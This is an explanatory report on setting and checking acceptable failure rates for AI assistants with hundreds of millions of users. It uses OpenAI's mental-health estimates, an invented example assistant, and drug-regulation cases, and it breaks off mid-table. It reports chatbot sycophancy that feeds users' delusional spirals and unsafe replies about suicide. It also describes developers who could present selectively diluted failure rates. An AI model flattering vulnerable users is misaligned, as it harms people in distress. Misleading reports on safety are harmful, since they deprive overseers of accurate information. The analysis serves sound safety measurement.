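# Setting and verifying acceptable failure rates for AI assistants with hundreds of millions of users

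## What a failure rate means when hundreds of millions of people use an assistant

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It runs on a language model that learned to produce plausible replies from a very large body of text. Its developer then trained the model further to follow rules of conduct, including what to do when a user mentions suicide, asks how much of a drug is dangerous or describes a plan to hurt someone. The assistant follows these rules most of the time, but not always, because replies are partly random, users phrase requests in ways that no tester thought of, and an assistant that follows the rules in a short exchange can break them in a long one.

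A *failure* is a response that breaks a written standard for how the assistant should behave. *Harm* is injury or loss to a person. A failure may cause no harm because the user ignores a dangerous answer, and a user may come to harm even after an acceptable answer.

The *count* of failures is how many happen in a given period, and the *failure rate* is that count divided by a stated denominator, such as all the messages, conversations or users in a week. A rate so low that failures hardly ever happen with a few thousand users still produces failures every day with hundreds of millions. Someone therefore has to decide how many failures are tolerable, and then show that the real number is lower. Drug regulators, courts and safety engineers have long made such decisions about medicines, products and machines. The practice is newer for AI assistants, and little data has been published.

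### OpenAI's October 2025 estimates

ChatGPT is the best-documented case. In mid-2025 its users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which summarizes an analysis by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. More than 700 million people used it each week, sending an average of roughly 25 messages each.

Some of those people were in serious distress. The main public source on how many is OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025). It estimates the *prevalence* of three kinds of conversation. Prevalence means the share of real traffic that contains a given kind of conversation or failure. The last two columns below convert the shares of users into numbers of people.

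| Kind of conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, at 800 million users | People a week, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Signs of suicidal thinking or planning | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

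The technology news site The Decoder calculated the head counts for 800 million users, roughly ChatGPT's weekly audience at the time. That audience has since grown by half. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published in September, mentions "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could cover more than one product. Rocha (2026), in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, giving the same number for ChatGPT itself. The final column assumes the shares have not changed since 2025, which may well be wrong. Two later OpenAI posts on the subject, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), contain no new prevalence figures.

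The table needs careful reading even for 2025. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only people whose conversations include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit indicators and indicators of suicidal thoughts, so dividing one by the other would not give a meaningful number of messages per person. The rows also can't be added to get a total, since some users show signs of more than one kind. OpenAI warned that the estimates may change materially as its methods mature, because these conversations are so uncommon that a small difference in measurement can change the result considerably.

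All these figures describe users, not how well the assistant behaved. A person who tells ChatGPT about a plan to end their life is part of the 0.15% whether the reply is dangerous or is careful and includes the number of a crisis line.

Press coverage did not always distinguish between users who showed signs of distress and users whose distress was caused by the chatbot. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* correctly reported the figures as shares of users who showed such signs. City AM's *ChatGPT* described the same people as millions "potentially exposed to serious mental health challenges during AI conversations", which makes the conversations sound like the cause. Chatbots may worsen some people's distress, but a count of distressed users cannot show this, because a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are distressed whatever it does.

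Most of the figures OpenAI published about the assistant's own conduct were relative. It estimated that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. A 65% cut could bring a failure rate down from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,900. Without the starting rate, a reader cannot tell how often ChatGPT still failed.

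The post does contain absolute scores, but only for deliberately hard tests. On more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated evaluation found the updated model compliant 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI picked these conversations because they were likely to draw bad responses, so the remaining 9% is not the share of suicidal users who got a bad answer. OpenAI itself cautioned that the error rates do not represent average *production traffic*, meaning the conversations real users have with a released assistant. In its May 2026 post, OpenAI reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but again gave no before or after rate for real use.

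### The example assistant

These posts don't include an absolute failure rate for real traffic, so the calculations here use an invented service. The *example assistant* has 500 million weekly users who send it 10 billion messages a week, and it responds once to each message.

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 500 million | Invented |
| Messages a week | 10 billion | Invented |
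| Share of messages about suicide or self-harm | 0.05% | Borrowed from OpenAI's 2025 estimate |
| Messages a week about suicide or self-harm | 5 million | Calculated |
| Share of those that get a failing response | 1 in 1,000 | Invented |
| Failing responses a week | 5,000 | Calculated |
| Failing responses a year | 260,000 | Calculated |
| Failing responses as a share of all messages | 1 in 2 million | Calculated |

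The example's invented volumes are realistic. They work out to 20 messages per user per week, a little below ChatGPT's 25 in mid-2025. The 0.05% borrowed from OpenAI fits less well, because OpenAI's category was signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, while the example includes any message about suicide or self-harm. The 1 in 1,000 figure was chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and is not evidence about any real product.

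That last figure is a *conditional failure rate*, the failure rate among only those conversations where a given failure is possible. Here it is counted in messages. The 1 in 2 million figure is the same 5,000 failures divided by all messages sent to the assistant that week, including requests for recipes and homework help.

### Why rates and counts pull judgement apart

Most people would probably call the example assistant very safe if they were told only that it fails once in 2 million messages. An average user, who sends 20 messages a week, would expect one failure of this kind in about 1,900 years. The same people might want the assistant taken offline if they were told only that it fails 5,000 times a week, or about 30 times an hour. OpenAI's prevalence estimates were also described in two very different ways, both accurate. The company's post described conversations that raise concerns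 about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare", while ABC7 News reported the same data under the title *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

The rate is the better guide to what one person faces, provided it is calculated for people in similar circumstances. The 1,900-year wait is for an average user, and hardly anyone at risk resembles the average. If someone sends the example assistant 50 messages about suicide over a bad month, and each response has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. A developer that looked only at the rate across all messages would miss this risk.

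Unlike counts, rates also allow fair comparison between two versions of a model or between a large service and a small one. If the example assistant's audience grew by half, as ChatGPT's did between October 2025 and September 2026, and its users kept the same habits, its failures would rise from 5,000 to 7,500 a week, although no user would be at greater risk. To hold the count at 5,000, the developer would have to cut the conditional failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,500. It is not obvious that a company is obliged to make this extra effort just because its assistant is popular, but without it, 2,500 more people a week might get a bad answer at a dangerous moment.

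Harmless traffic dilutes the overall failure rate. Suppose office workers start sending the example assistant an extra 10 billion messages a week about spreadsheets. The failure rate across all messages halves, to 1 in 4 million, but just as many people get a failing response about suicide. The choice of denominator can therefore change how safe an assistant looks even when its behavior stays the same.

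A count of failures leaves out the acceptable responses. In the week of the 5,000 failures, the example assistant also gave 4,995,000 acceptable responses to messages about suicide or self-harm, and some of them may have helped. The developer could bring the count of dangerous answers close to zero by having the assistant refuse the whole subject, but it would then turn away people in crisis millions of times a week.

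Still, the number of failures matters in its own right, because people experience failures one at a time. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a California court had joined together several lawsuits over ChatGPT and users' mental health, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. A developer with enough users can have a very low failure rate and still have many such cases. Whoever sets a limit has to decide whether it applies to the rate, the count or both.

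Neither number accounts for *severity*, which is how bad the consequences of a failure could be. Leaving out a crisis line's number and describing a method of suicide both break the standard. The example assistant is much safer if 4,990 of its 5,000 weekly failures are of the first kind than if half are of the second. OpenAI's relative figures have the same weakness because they cover all responses that "do not fully comply" with its standards. That total could fall by 65% even if the small number of responses that could do the most damage fell much less or not at all.

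### How anyone could know the rate

We know the example assistant's failure rate only because it is made up, whereas a real developer has to estimate its assistant's rate. This requires a *grader*, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. In 2025, OpenAI used both, with psychiatrists and psychologists reviewing more than 1,800 responses and automated evaluations scoring larger sets of test conversations. Graders make mistakes, and clinicians sometimes disagree about what a good response is.

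Even with a perfect grader, the developer sees only a sample of conversations, which may contain unusually few failures by chance. Suppose it runs 3,000 independent test conversations about suicide, representative of real ones, and finds no failures. An assistant that fails 1 time in 1,000 would produce this result about 5% of the time. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but not that it is much lower. This limit is the *upper confidence bound*, the highest rate still compatible with the test results at a stated level of confidence. The developer could also report no failures after only 100 conversations, but the upper bound would then be about 3%.

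People outside the company usually learn of such tests from a *system card*, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. OpenAI gave more detail on its October 2025 work in an addendum to GPT-5's system card, and said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for later models. Developers normally publish a system card when they release the model, so it can include test results but not how often the model fails with real users in the following months.

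A developer or regulator that wants to do better than this needs to set a *limit*, the highest rate it will tolerate for one kind of failure. To choose the limit, it needs a *risk acceptance criterion*, a rule fixed in advance for judging whether a risk is tolerable. It also needs a way to verify that the real rate is below the limit. For the example assistant, a reviewer who drew messages at random from all its traffic would have to read 2 million, on average, to find one failing response about suicide or self-harm.

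## Defining the failure and choosing what to count

Before reviewers look for the one failing response in 2 million messages, the developer needs a written standard for what counts as a failure. Without one, reviewers with different ideas of failure will report different rates for the same assistant, and those rates sometimes differ severalfold.

### Writing the standard

A usable standard is based on things a grader can look for in the text. "Does not describe a method of suicide" leaves much less to the grader's judgment than "responds with care". The standard must also define how bad a response has to be to fail. *VERA-MH*, an open-source test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, has three main grades: best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, and high potential for harm. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation study of the test, OpenAI's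 GPT-4o model gave 450 ratings as the grader. Of these, 27.8% were best practice, 36.0% suboptimal and 21.8% high potential for harm, and the rest were "not relevant". A developer that counted only the worst grade as a failure would report a failure rate of about 22%, while one that also counted suboptimal responses would report about 58%.

OpenAI has described what it counts as a failure in two ways. Its October 2025 post counts responses that do not fully comply with the company's desired behavior. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, counts only responses with content that company policy disallows. A cold, unhelpful reply could presumably fail the first test and pass the second. Yet the addendum's mental health scores for the new and old models (0.926 and 0.273) match the post's compliance rates (92% and 27%), and the emotional reliance scores match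 too. These look like the same results under two descriptions, and it is unclear which standard the graders applied.

A standard should also specify how much information about the user the grader gets. Advice to fast may be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, had an automated grader score 5,657 real health conversations twice, first without context and then with a profile drawn from the user's earlier conversations. Adding the profile raised the share rated high-risk by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the country. About a quarter of the conversations that had passed without the profile failed when it was added. Grading with a profile is fair only if the assistant could see those earlier conversations, which depends on its memory features.

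### Ranking failures by severity

Suppose the example assistant's developer sorts its 5,000 weekly failures into three grades. The split is invented.

| Grade | Example | Failures a week | Rate among messages about suicide or self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Describes a method of suicide | 50 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Serious | Overlooks a clear statement of intent | 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Minor | Kind and sensible, but omits a crisis line | 4,450 | About 1 in 1,100 |

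Developers can write a severity scale themselves or ask other people to rate the risks. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines a four-level scale for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, and confirming a delusion is severe. For *GrandGuard* (2026), a safety test for chatbots used by older people, participants rated how much harm could follow if a chatbot mishandled each of 13 types of risk. The researchers used these ratings to set each type's share of the test.

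*Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses separate seven-point scales for how likely harm is for a particular user and how severe it would be. Separating the two is sensible in principle, but experts may struggle to do it. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses on both likelihood and severity. The two scores had a correlation of 0.91, so the second added little to the first.

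### From a failing response to harm

All these scales rate the text of the assistant's replies. Any harm usually happens where the developer can't see it, and most studies of chatbots and suicide test the replies without tracking what happens to the people who read them.

The missing number is the chance that a failing response leads to harm that an acceptable one would have avoided. The example assistant's 260,000 failures a year would cause 260 harms if that chance were 1 in 1,000, but only two or three if it were 1 in 100,000. We cannot determine from existing research which chance is closer to the truth.

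Sharma and colleagues come nearest to an estimate. They used AI models to grade 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers then searched the moderate and severe cases for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048% of all conversations. Because the 0.048% includes moderate cases, dividing it by the 0.076% does not give the share of severe cases in which distortion happened. The 0.048% is also probably too low, because people who regret following an assistant's advice have little reason to come back and tell it. It doesn't measure injuries either, since people can hold a false belief, and even act on it, without being harmed.

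Other researchers start with cases of harm and study the chats involved. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear. But since everyone in the sample reported harm, the logs cannot show how many people receive the same flattery without being harmed.

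Medical records have a similar gap. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish study that found a growing number of psychiatric notes mentioning chatbot use with potentially harmful consequences. Out of about 54,000 patients, the researchers identified 38 with such notes. The true number could be much higher, since clinicians may not ask about chatbots. A medical note also does not show whether the chatbot broke its developer's standard.

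In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) want to connect the two kinds of evidence by asking patients to donate transcripts and linking these to records of hospital admissions and self-harm. They warn against relying on text alone, because two people can write similar words in very different states of mind. Until such data exist, a limit on failures controls how many bad responses people receive, but its effect on harm is largely a guess.

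### How much the definition changes the count

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) measured how much a failure count depends on how failure is defined. Broadwater ran 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety test built around risks named in regulations and policies, 100 times each, which gave 9,000 responses per model. An automated grader labeled every response. Broadwater then counted failures for Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B under three progressively wider definitions.

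| What counts as a failure | Gemma, failures per 100,000 queries | GPT-OSS, failures per 100,000 queries | Gemma's rate divided by GPT-OSS's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.25 |
| Harmful content, or no explicit refusal of a harmful request | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.37 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.49 |

Gemma's failure count more than triples when a missing refusal counts as a failure, and GPT-OSS's more than quadruples when gibberish does. Gemma looks worse under every definition, but it can look 2.5 or 11 times worse depending on which one is used. The middle definition is also debatable because it counts a safe, ethical answer to a harmful request as a failure if the model never explicitly refuses. Some developers would prefer that answer to a flat refusal.

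These projections apply only to traffic that resembles the 90 prompts. They also describe two small models, so the rates are little evidence of how often today's leading assistants fail. But a leading assistant's failure count could easily depend on which failures are included too. The example assistant's developer could truthfully publish a figure of 50 failures a week by counting only critical ones, 550 by adding serious ones, or 5,000 by also including minor ones.

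### When experts disagree about what failed

Clinicians often disagree about whether a response is desirable, even when they have guidance. Those who graded responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement may be due to chance, since two clinicians who each rejected a fifth of responses at random would still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

Two clinicians who grade the same 1,000 responses might disagree on 250 of them. If one clinician is the stricter in every disagreement, she will count 250 more failures than her colleague. If the disagreements cancel out, they will report the same failure rate but disagree about which responses failed. A limit of 1 in 1,000 allows one failure in this sample, so the clinicians disagree on 250 times as many responses as the limit allows to fail. They would probably agree more often about ordinary conversations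 than about the difficult ones OpenAI selected, but they would have to agree far more often for their grades to be useful in checking such a low limit.

Hiring more graders and averaging their scores may not help. The three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues trained together for 90 minutes, yet their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight qualities. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and researchers usually call anything under 0.40 poor. Responses about suicide and self-harm were among those the psychiatrists disagreed on most.

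The psychiatrists also disagreed in consistent ways. One gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5 for setting boundaries because they wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The developer can settle this dispute by writing down whether the reminder is required, so that graders only have to check whether it is there.

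Some disputes are harder to settle with a written definition. A developer could reasonably set a very low limit for failures that nearly all experts recognize, such as describing a method of suicide, and a looser one for matters of tone. But some disagreement remains even over broad categories of severity. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, the automated grader and individual clinicians disagreed in about 8% of comparisons about whether a response had high potential for harm.

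### Choosing the denominator

After defining the failures, the developer has to choose what to divide them by. The table below does this for the example assistant's 5,000 weekly failures. It assumes five messages per conversation, all on the same subject, and at most one failure per conversation or user.

| Denominator | Number in a week | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 10 billion | 1 in 2 million |
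| All conversations | 2 billion | 1 in 400,000 |
| All users | 500 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Messages about suicide or self-harm | 5 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 1 million | 1 in 200 |
| The 0.15% of users at highest risk | 750,000 | 1 in 150 |

The highest rate is about 13,000 times the lowest. The last three rows are more useful for setting a limit because harmless traffic does not dilute them.

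In a given week, the failures would reach 1 in 100,000 users if they were spread evenly, but 1 in 150 of the users at highest risk if they all fell on that group. The second figure is only an illustration, because OpenAI's 0.15% covers a narrower category than the example's messages, and some of the failures would reach people outside it.

A weekly figure also doesn't show how long people stay at risk. If the same 750,000 people were in the highest-risk group all year, each would have about a 29% chance of at least one failure. If the group changed completely every week, 39 million people would each have a 1 in 150 chance of a failure. The developer would see 5,000 failures a week in both cases.

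### How the risk adds up for one person

The 5% risk for someone who sends 50 messages about suicide over a bad month follows from a general formula. If each response independently fails with probability *p*, then *n* responses are all acceptable with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 3% for 30 relevant messages and 26% for 300.

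The share of users who see a failure depends heavily on whether failures are independent. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 writes in a way that makes the assistant fail every time, and it never fails anyone else. If everyone sends 30 messages, the failure rate per message is 1 in 1,000, but only 0.1% of users see a failure, and each of them sees 30.

Real conversations show both effects. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their automated grader rated roughly one conversation in five high-risk, and between 52% and 62% of users, depending on the country, had at least one such conversation. The 754 people who asked about health had about 21 health conversations each on average. If each person had had 21 conversations, each with an independent one-in-five chance of being high-risk, almost everyone would have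 had at least one high-risk conversation. So either a few heavy users account for a large share of the conversations, or the risky responses cluster around certain people and topics, or both. The ratings measure risk, and the researchers did not observe what happened to anyone's health.

### Failures that build up over long conversations

So far *p* has been the same for every message, but an assistant can get worse as a conversation goes on. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real chat histories from 18 users who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, and had newer models write the next reply. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. They had picked these histories because the original chatbot behaved badly in them, so neither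 figure estimates how often models fail in ordinary use. The increase is more informative, because a test with short histories would miss it.

When the failure rate changes during a conversation, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), with a separate *p* for each response. If the example assistant's failure rate rose steadily from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 over 30 messages, the chance of at least one failure would be about 15%. An estimate based only on opening messages would be 3%.

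Reports on long conversations should state whether they count individual responses or whole conversations. OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in a set of difficult long conversations, but did not define reliability. If 95% of individual responses were acceptable and failures were independent, a conversation with 40 responses would have an 87% chance of containing at least one unacceptable response. The chance would be 5% if the figure instead meant that 95% of conversations contained no unacceptable responses.

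Some conversations go wrong even though a grader would pass every response. Morrin and colleagues describe users who sleep less, withdraw from other people and become absorbed in the chatbot, although it never writes anything overtly unsafe. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) likewise traces the factors that worsen psychosis to extended interaction rather than individual responses. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, offer a possible mechanism. In their simulations, even a perfectly rational user can become confident of something false by talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements does not prevent this, because it can still select truths that support what the user already believes. The simulations don't measure how often this happens to real people, but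 they show why checking each message for false claims may not be enough.

To count such failures, the developer needs a standard for the whole conversation. That standard might be that the assistant must not go ten responses without questioning a user's belief that strangers are following them. Morrin and colleagues also suggest measuring how many turns pass before the first high-risk sign appears. Since these spirals can last for weeks and users can open a new conversation at any time, one user's activity over a month may be a better unit than a single conversation.

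### How this step goes wrong

A developer can mislead people at this stage even if every number it publishes is accurate. The example assistant's owner could announce one failure in 2 million messages without mentioning the users at risk. It could also dilute the at-risk group by accident, because software has to pick out the relevant messages. OpenAI acknowledges that catching a useful share of such rare conversations means tolerating false alarms. If the software flags 5 million harmless messages along with the 5 million relevant ones, the conditional failure rate appears to fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, even though the number of failures is the same.

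The definition can also change between reports. If the example developer stopped counting a missing crisis line as a failure, its weekly total would drop 89%, from 5,000 to 550, without any change to the assistant. Some changes are justified, because people discover new kinds of failure and better ways to detect old ones. OpenAI has warned that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. A developer can keep its reports comparable by grading the old model or an old sample of conversations under the new definition and publishing both results. OpenAI did this in October 2025, when it ran its new mental health and emotional reliance tests on both the August model and its replacement.

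## How drug regulators decide that a rare harm is acceptable

Once a developer has defined what counts as a failure, it needs a rule for how many failures to tolerate. Drug regulators, who have decades of experience with this problem, have never settled on one tolerable rate for all medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, although it wipes out the infection-fighting white blood cells of nearly 1 in 100 patients. RotaShield, an infant vaccine, left the market because it caused a blocked bowel in about 1 in 10,000 infants. Regulators judge each product for a named use in a named group of people, approve it on limited evidence, and then watch for harms that did not appear before approval.

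### Weighing benefits against risks

US law requires a new drug to be safe and effective for the uses on its label. Every drug can have side effects, so in practice "safe" means the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes how the agency reaches that judgment.

FDA reviewers look at the disease and at the treatments that already exist. A serious risk is easier to accept if the disease is grave and nothing else works. The agency tolerates less risk when safer treatments are available, or when the drug is preventive and the people taking it may be healthy. Reviewers also examine the evidence of benefit and harm and assess how much remains uncertain. Some uncertainty is inevitable, and the FDA gives the frequency of rare serious side effects as an example. Reviewers then consider what could reduce the risk or the uncertainty,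 such as a warning on the label, limits on who may prescribe the drug, or another study after approval.

The FDA may still approve a drug with a serious risk. The drug may help patients who aren't helped by other treatments, or the maker may find a lower dose that works almost as well. The FDA can also limit the label to a subgroup that benefits more. And if patients can tell early whether the drug is working, those it doesn't help can stop before they have been exposed to much of the risk.

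The FDA decides for the intended population as a whole, so it can reject a drug that some well-informed patients would choose to take. With opioids, it also counts harm to people who misuse the drug or swallow it by accident. It weighs all this without a formula, which makes the method flexible but hard for outsiders to check, because there is no numerical limit to compare its decisions against.

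### What a drug trial can detect

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) writes technical standards that drug regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan share. *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) covers drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening. ICH anticipates that about 1,500 people will have taken such a drug before approval, including those who took it only briefly. Between 300 and 600 of them should take it for six months and 100 for a year.

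These numbers are small, which limits what the trials can show. According to the guideline, if none of the 100 people treated for a year has a serious side effect, the true yearly rate is probably no higher than 3%. This follows from the rule of three, which a later section applies to assistants. Trials are not expected to characterize side effects that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

European drug labels sort side effects into five standard frequency classes. The last column below gives the chance that at least one person in a group of 1,500 has the side effect, if it occurs at the lowest rate its class allows.

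| Class | Share of patients affected | Chance of at least one case in 1,500 people |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | Nearly 100% |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Nearly 100% |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 78% |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 14% |
| Very rare | Less than 1 in 10,000 | Under 14% |

Even these chances overstate how likely researchers are to detect a harm, because one case rarely shows that the drug caused it. People also fall ill without taking the drug, so researchers need enough cases to see a difference between those who took it and those who did not.

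ICH allows exceptions. Developers may need to study more people if similar drugs have caused a specific serious harm, if the benefit is small, or if the drug is given to healthy people to prevent disease and only a few of them will benefit. They may study fewer if the disease is rare.

### Watching after approval

Because drug trials are too small to detect rare harms, regulators rely heavily on *spontaneous reports*, in which a doctor, patient or manufacturer tells them about a suspected side effect. Analysts search these reports for a *signal*, a pattern that deserves investigation. Suppose liver failure makes up 2% of reports about one drug and 0.2% of reports about all others. The tenfold difference is a good reason to investigate, though it does not prove that the drug damages livers.

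Reports of side effects help regulators notice a problem, but they are a poor way to measure it because most side effects are never reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that the typical reporting system missed 94% of cases. At that rate, 15 reports would mean 250 cases. The share of cases reported varies a lot, since doctors are more likely to report a side effect that is severe, new or in the news. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug without trouble.

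Researchers measure a rare harm by comparing the medical records of people who took the drug with those of similar people who didn't. If the risk looks real, the regulator can add a warning to the label, restrict who gets the drug, require monitoring, or seek its withdrawal. Manufacturers often withdraw a drug before a regulator forces them to.

### RotaShield

In August 1998, the FDA licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine in the United States against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in young children. In the trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had *intussusception*, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it, compared with 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo. The FDA approved the vaccine because chance could easily explain that difference, and the label mentioned the cases.

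By July 1999, the US reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception after vaccination. Roughly that many cases would be expected by chance within a week of vaccination, given 1.5 million doses and a background rate of about 1 infant in 2,000 each year. But the system was bound to have missed many cases, and early results from studies in California and Minnesota also pointed to a risk. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked doctors to stop using the vaccine while it investigated, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October.

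*Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* (Murphy et al., 2001) compared 429 infants who had intussusception with 1,763 who did not. It estimated that the vaccine caused one case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. Later estimates were closer to 1 in 10,000.

The makers of the next two vaccines had to run far larger trials. *Safety and Efficacy of a Pentavalent Human–Bovine (WC3) Reassortant Rotavirus Vaccine* (Vesikari et al., 2006) reports a trial of RotaTeq in 68,038 infants, half of whom received a placebo. Within 42 days of a dose, six vaccinated infants and five in the placebo group had intussusception. The trial of the other vaccine, Rotarix, included 63,225 infants and found six cases in the vaccine group and seven in the placebo group.

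Even trials of this size left considerable uncertainty. The RotaTeq result was statistically compatible with a sixfold increase in risk. After both vaccines had reached millions of infants, CDC researchers found that they cause intussusception in between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000 US infants. At that rate, the 34,000 infants who received RotaTeq in the trial would have had at most two extra cases. Regulators kept both vaccines on the market.

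### Clozapine

Some people with schizophrenia get little relief from standard drugs. *Clozapine for the Treatment-Resistant Schizophrenic* (Kane et al., 1988) reports a randomized trial of 268 such patients, in which 30% improved on clozapine and 4% improved on an older drug. But clozapine can cause *agranulocytosis*, a near-total loss of the white blood cells that fight bacteria. Several European countries had restricted the drug in the 1970s after a cluster of deaths in Finland.

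The FDA approved clozapine in 1989 for patients whom other drugs had failed, on condition that they had a weekly blood test. Pharmacists could not dispense the next week's pills without the result. Alvir and colleagues (1993), in *Clozapine-Induced Agranulocytosis*, followed 11,555 of the first American patients. Of these, 73 developed agranulocytosis, a severe loss of the white blood cells that fight infection, and two died. The estimated risk of developing it within a year was about 0.8%. The blood tests let doctors stop the drug in most of these cases before the patient caught a fatal infection, though they did not prevent the condition itself.

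The controls on clozapine also did some harm. Doctors and pharmacies had to register with a central program, and patients could lose access to a drug they depended on because of missing paperwork. In November 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the program's reporting requirements were unnecessary for safe use. The agency decided that the extra control no longer justified the burden on patients, so it stopped enforcing the program in February 2025 and formally ended it in June. The label still carries the FDA's most prominent kind of warning and still recommends regular blood tests, but a missing result no longer blocks a prescription.

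### Natalizumab

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord. In a two-year trial it cut relapses by about two-thirds and slowed the build-up of disability. The FDA approved it in November 2004. Three months later its makers suspended sales because two patients had developed *progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (PML), a viral brain infection that often kills or disables.

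*Evaluation of Patients Treated with Natalizumab for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy* (Yousry and colleagues, 2006) then assessed 3,116 people who had taken the drug in trials. It confirmed three cases, or about 1 in 1,000 patients treated for an average of 18 months. With so few cases, the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.2 to 2.8 in 1,000.

Patients asked for the drug back, and in June 2006 the FDA allowed its return under strict conditions. Only registered doctors could prescribe it, only registered centers could infuse it, and staff had to check each patient for new symptoms before every dose.

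The rate turned out to be higher than estimated. Bloomgren and colleagues (2012), in *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, counted 212 cases among 99,571 patients, or 2.1 in 1,000, and about a fifth of the 212 had died. The FDA kept natalizumab on the market, partly because researchers had learned to identify the patients most at risk. Patients without antibodies to the virus had a risk of at most 0.09 in 1,000. The risk was 11.1 in 1,000 for patients who had antibodies, had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, and had been on natalizumab for more than two years. The risk therefore differed more than a hundredfold between the two groups, and a blood test for the antibodies let doctors and patients take this into account.

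### Why RotaShield left the market and clozapine stayed

| Product | Serious harm | Approximate rate | People who took it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotaTeq and Rotarix | Blocked bowel | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Healthy infants | Stayed on the market |
| RotaShield | Blocked bowel | 1 in 10,000 | Healthy infants | Withdrawn |
| Natalizumab | Brain infection | 1 in 470 | People with multiple sclerosis | Returned with restrictions |
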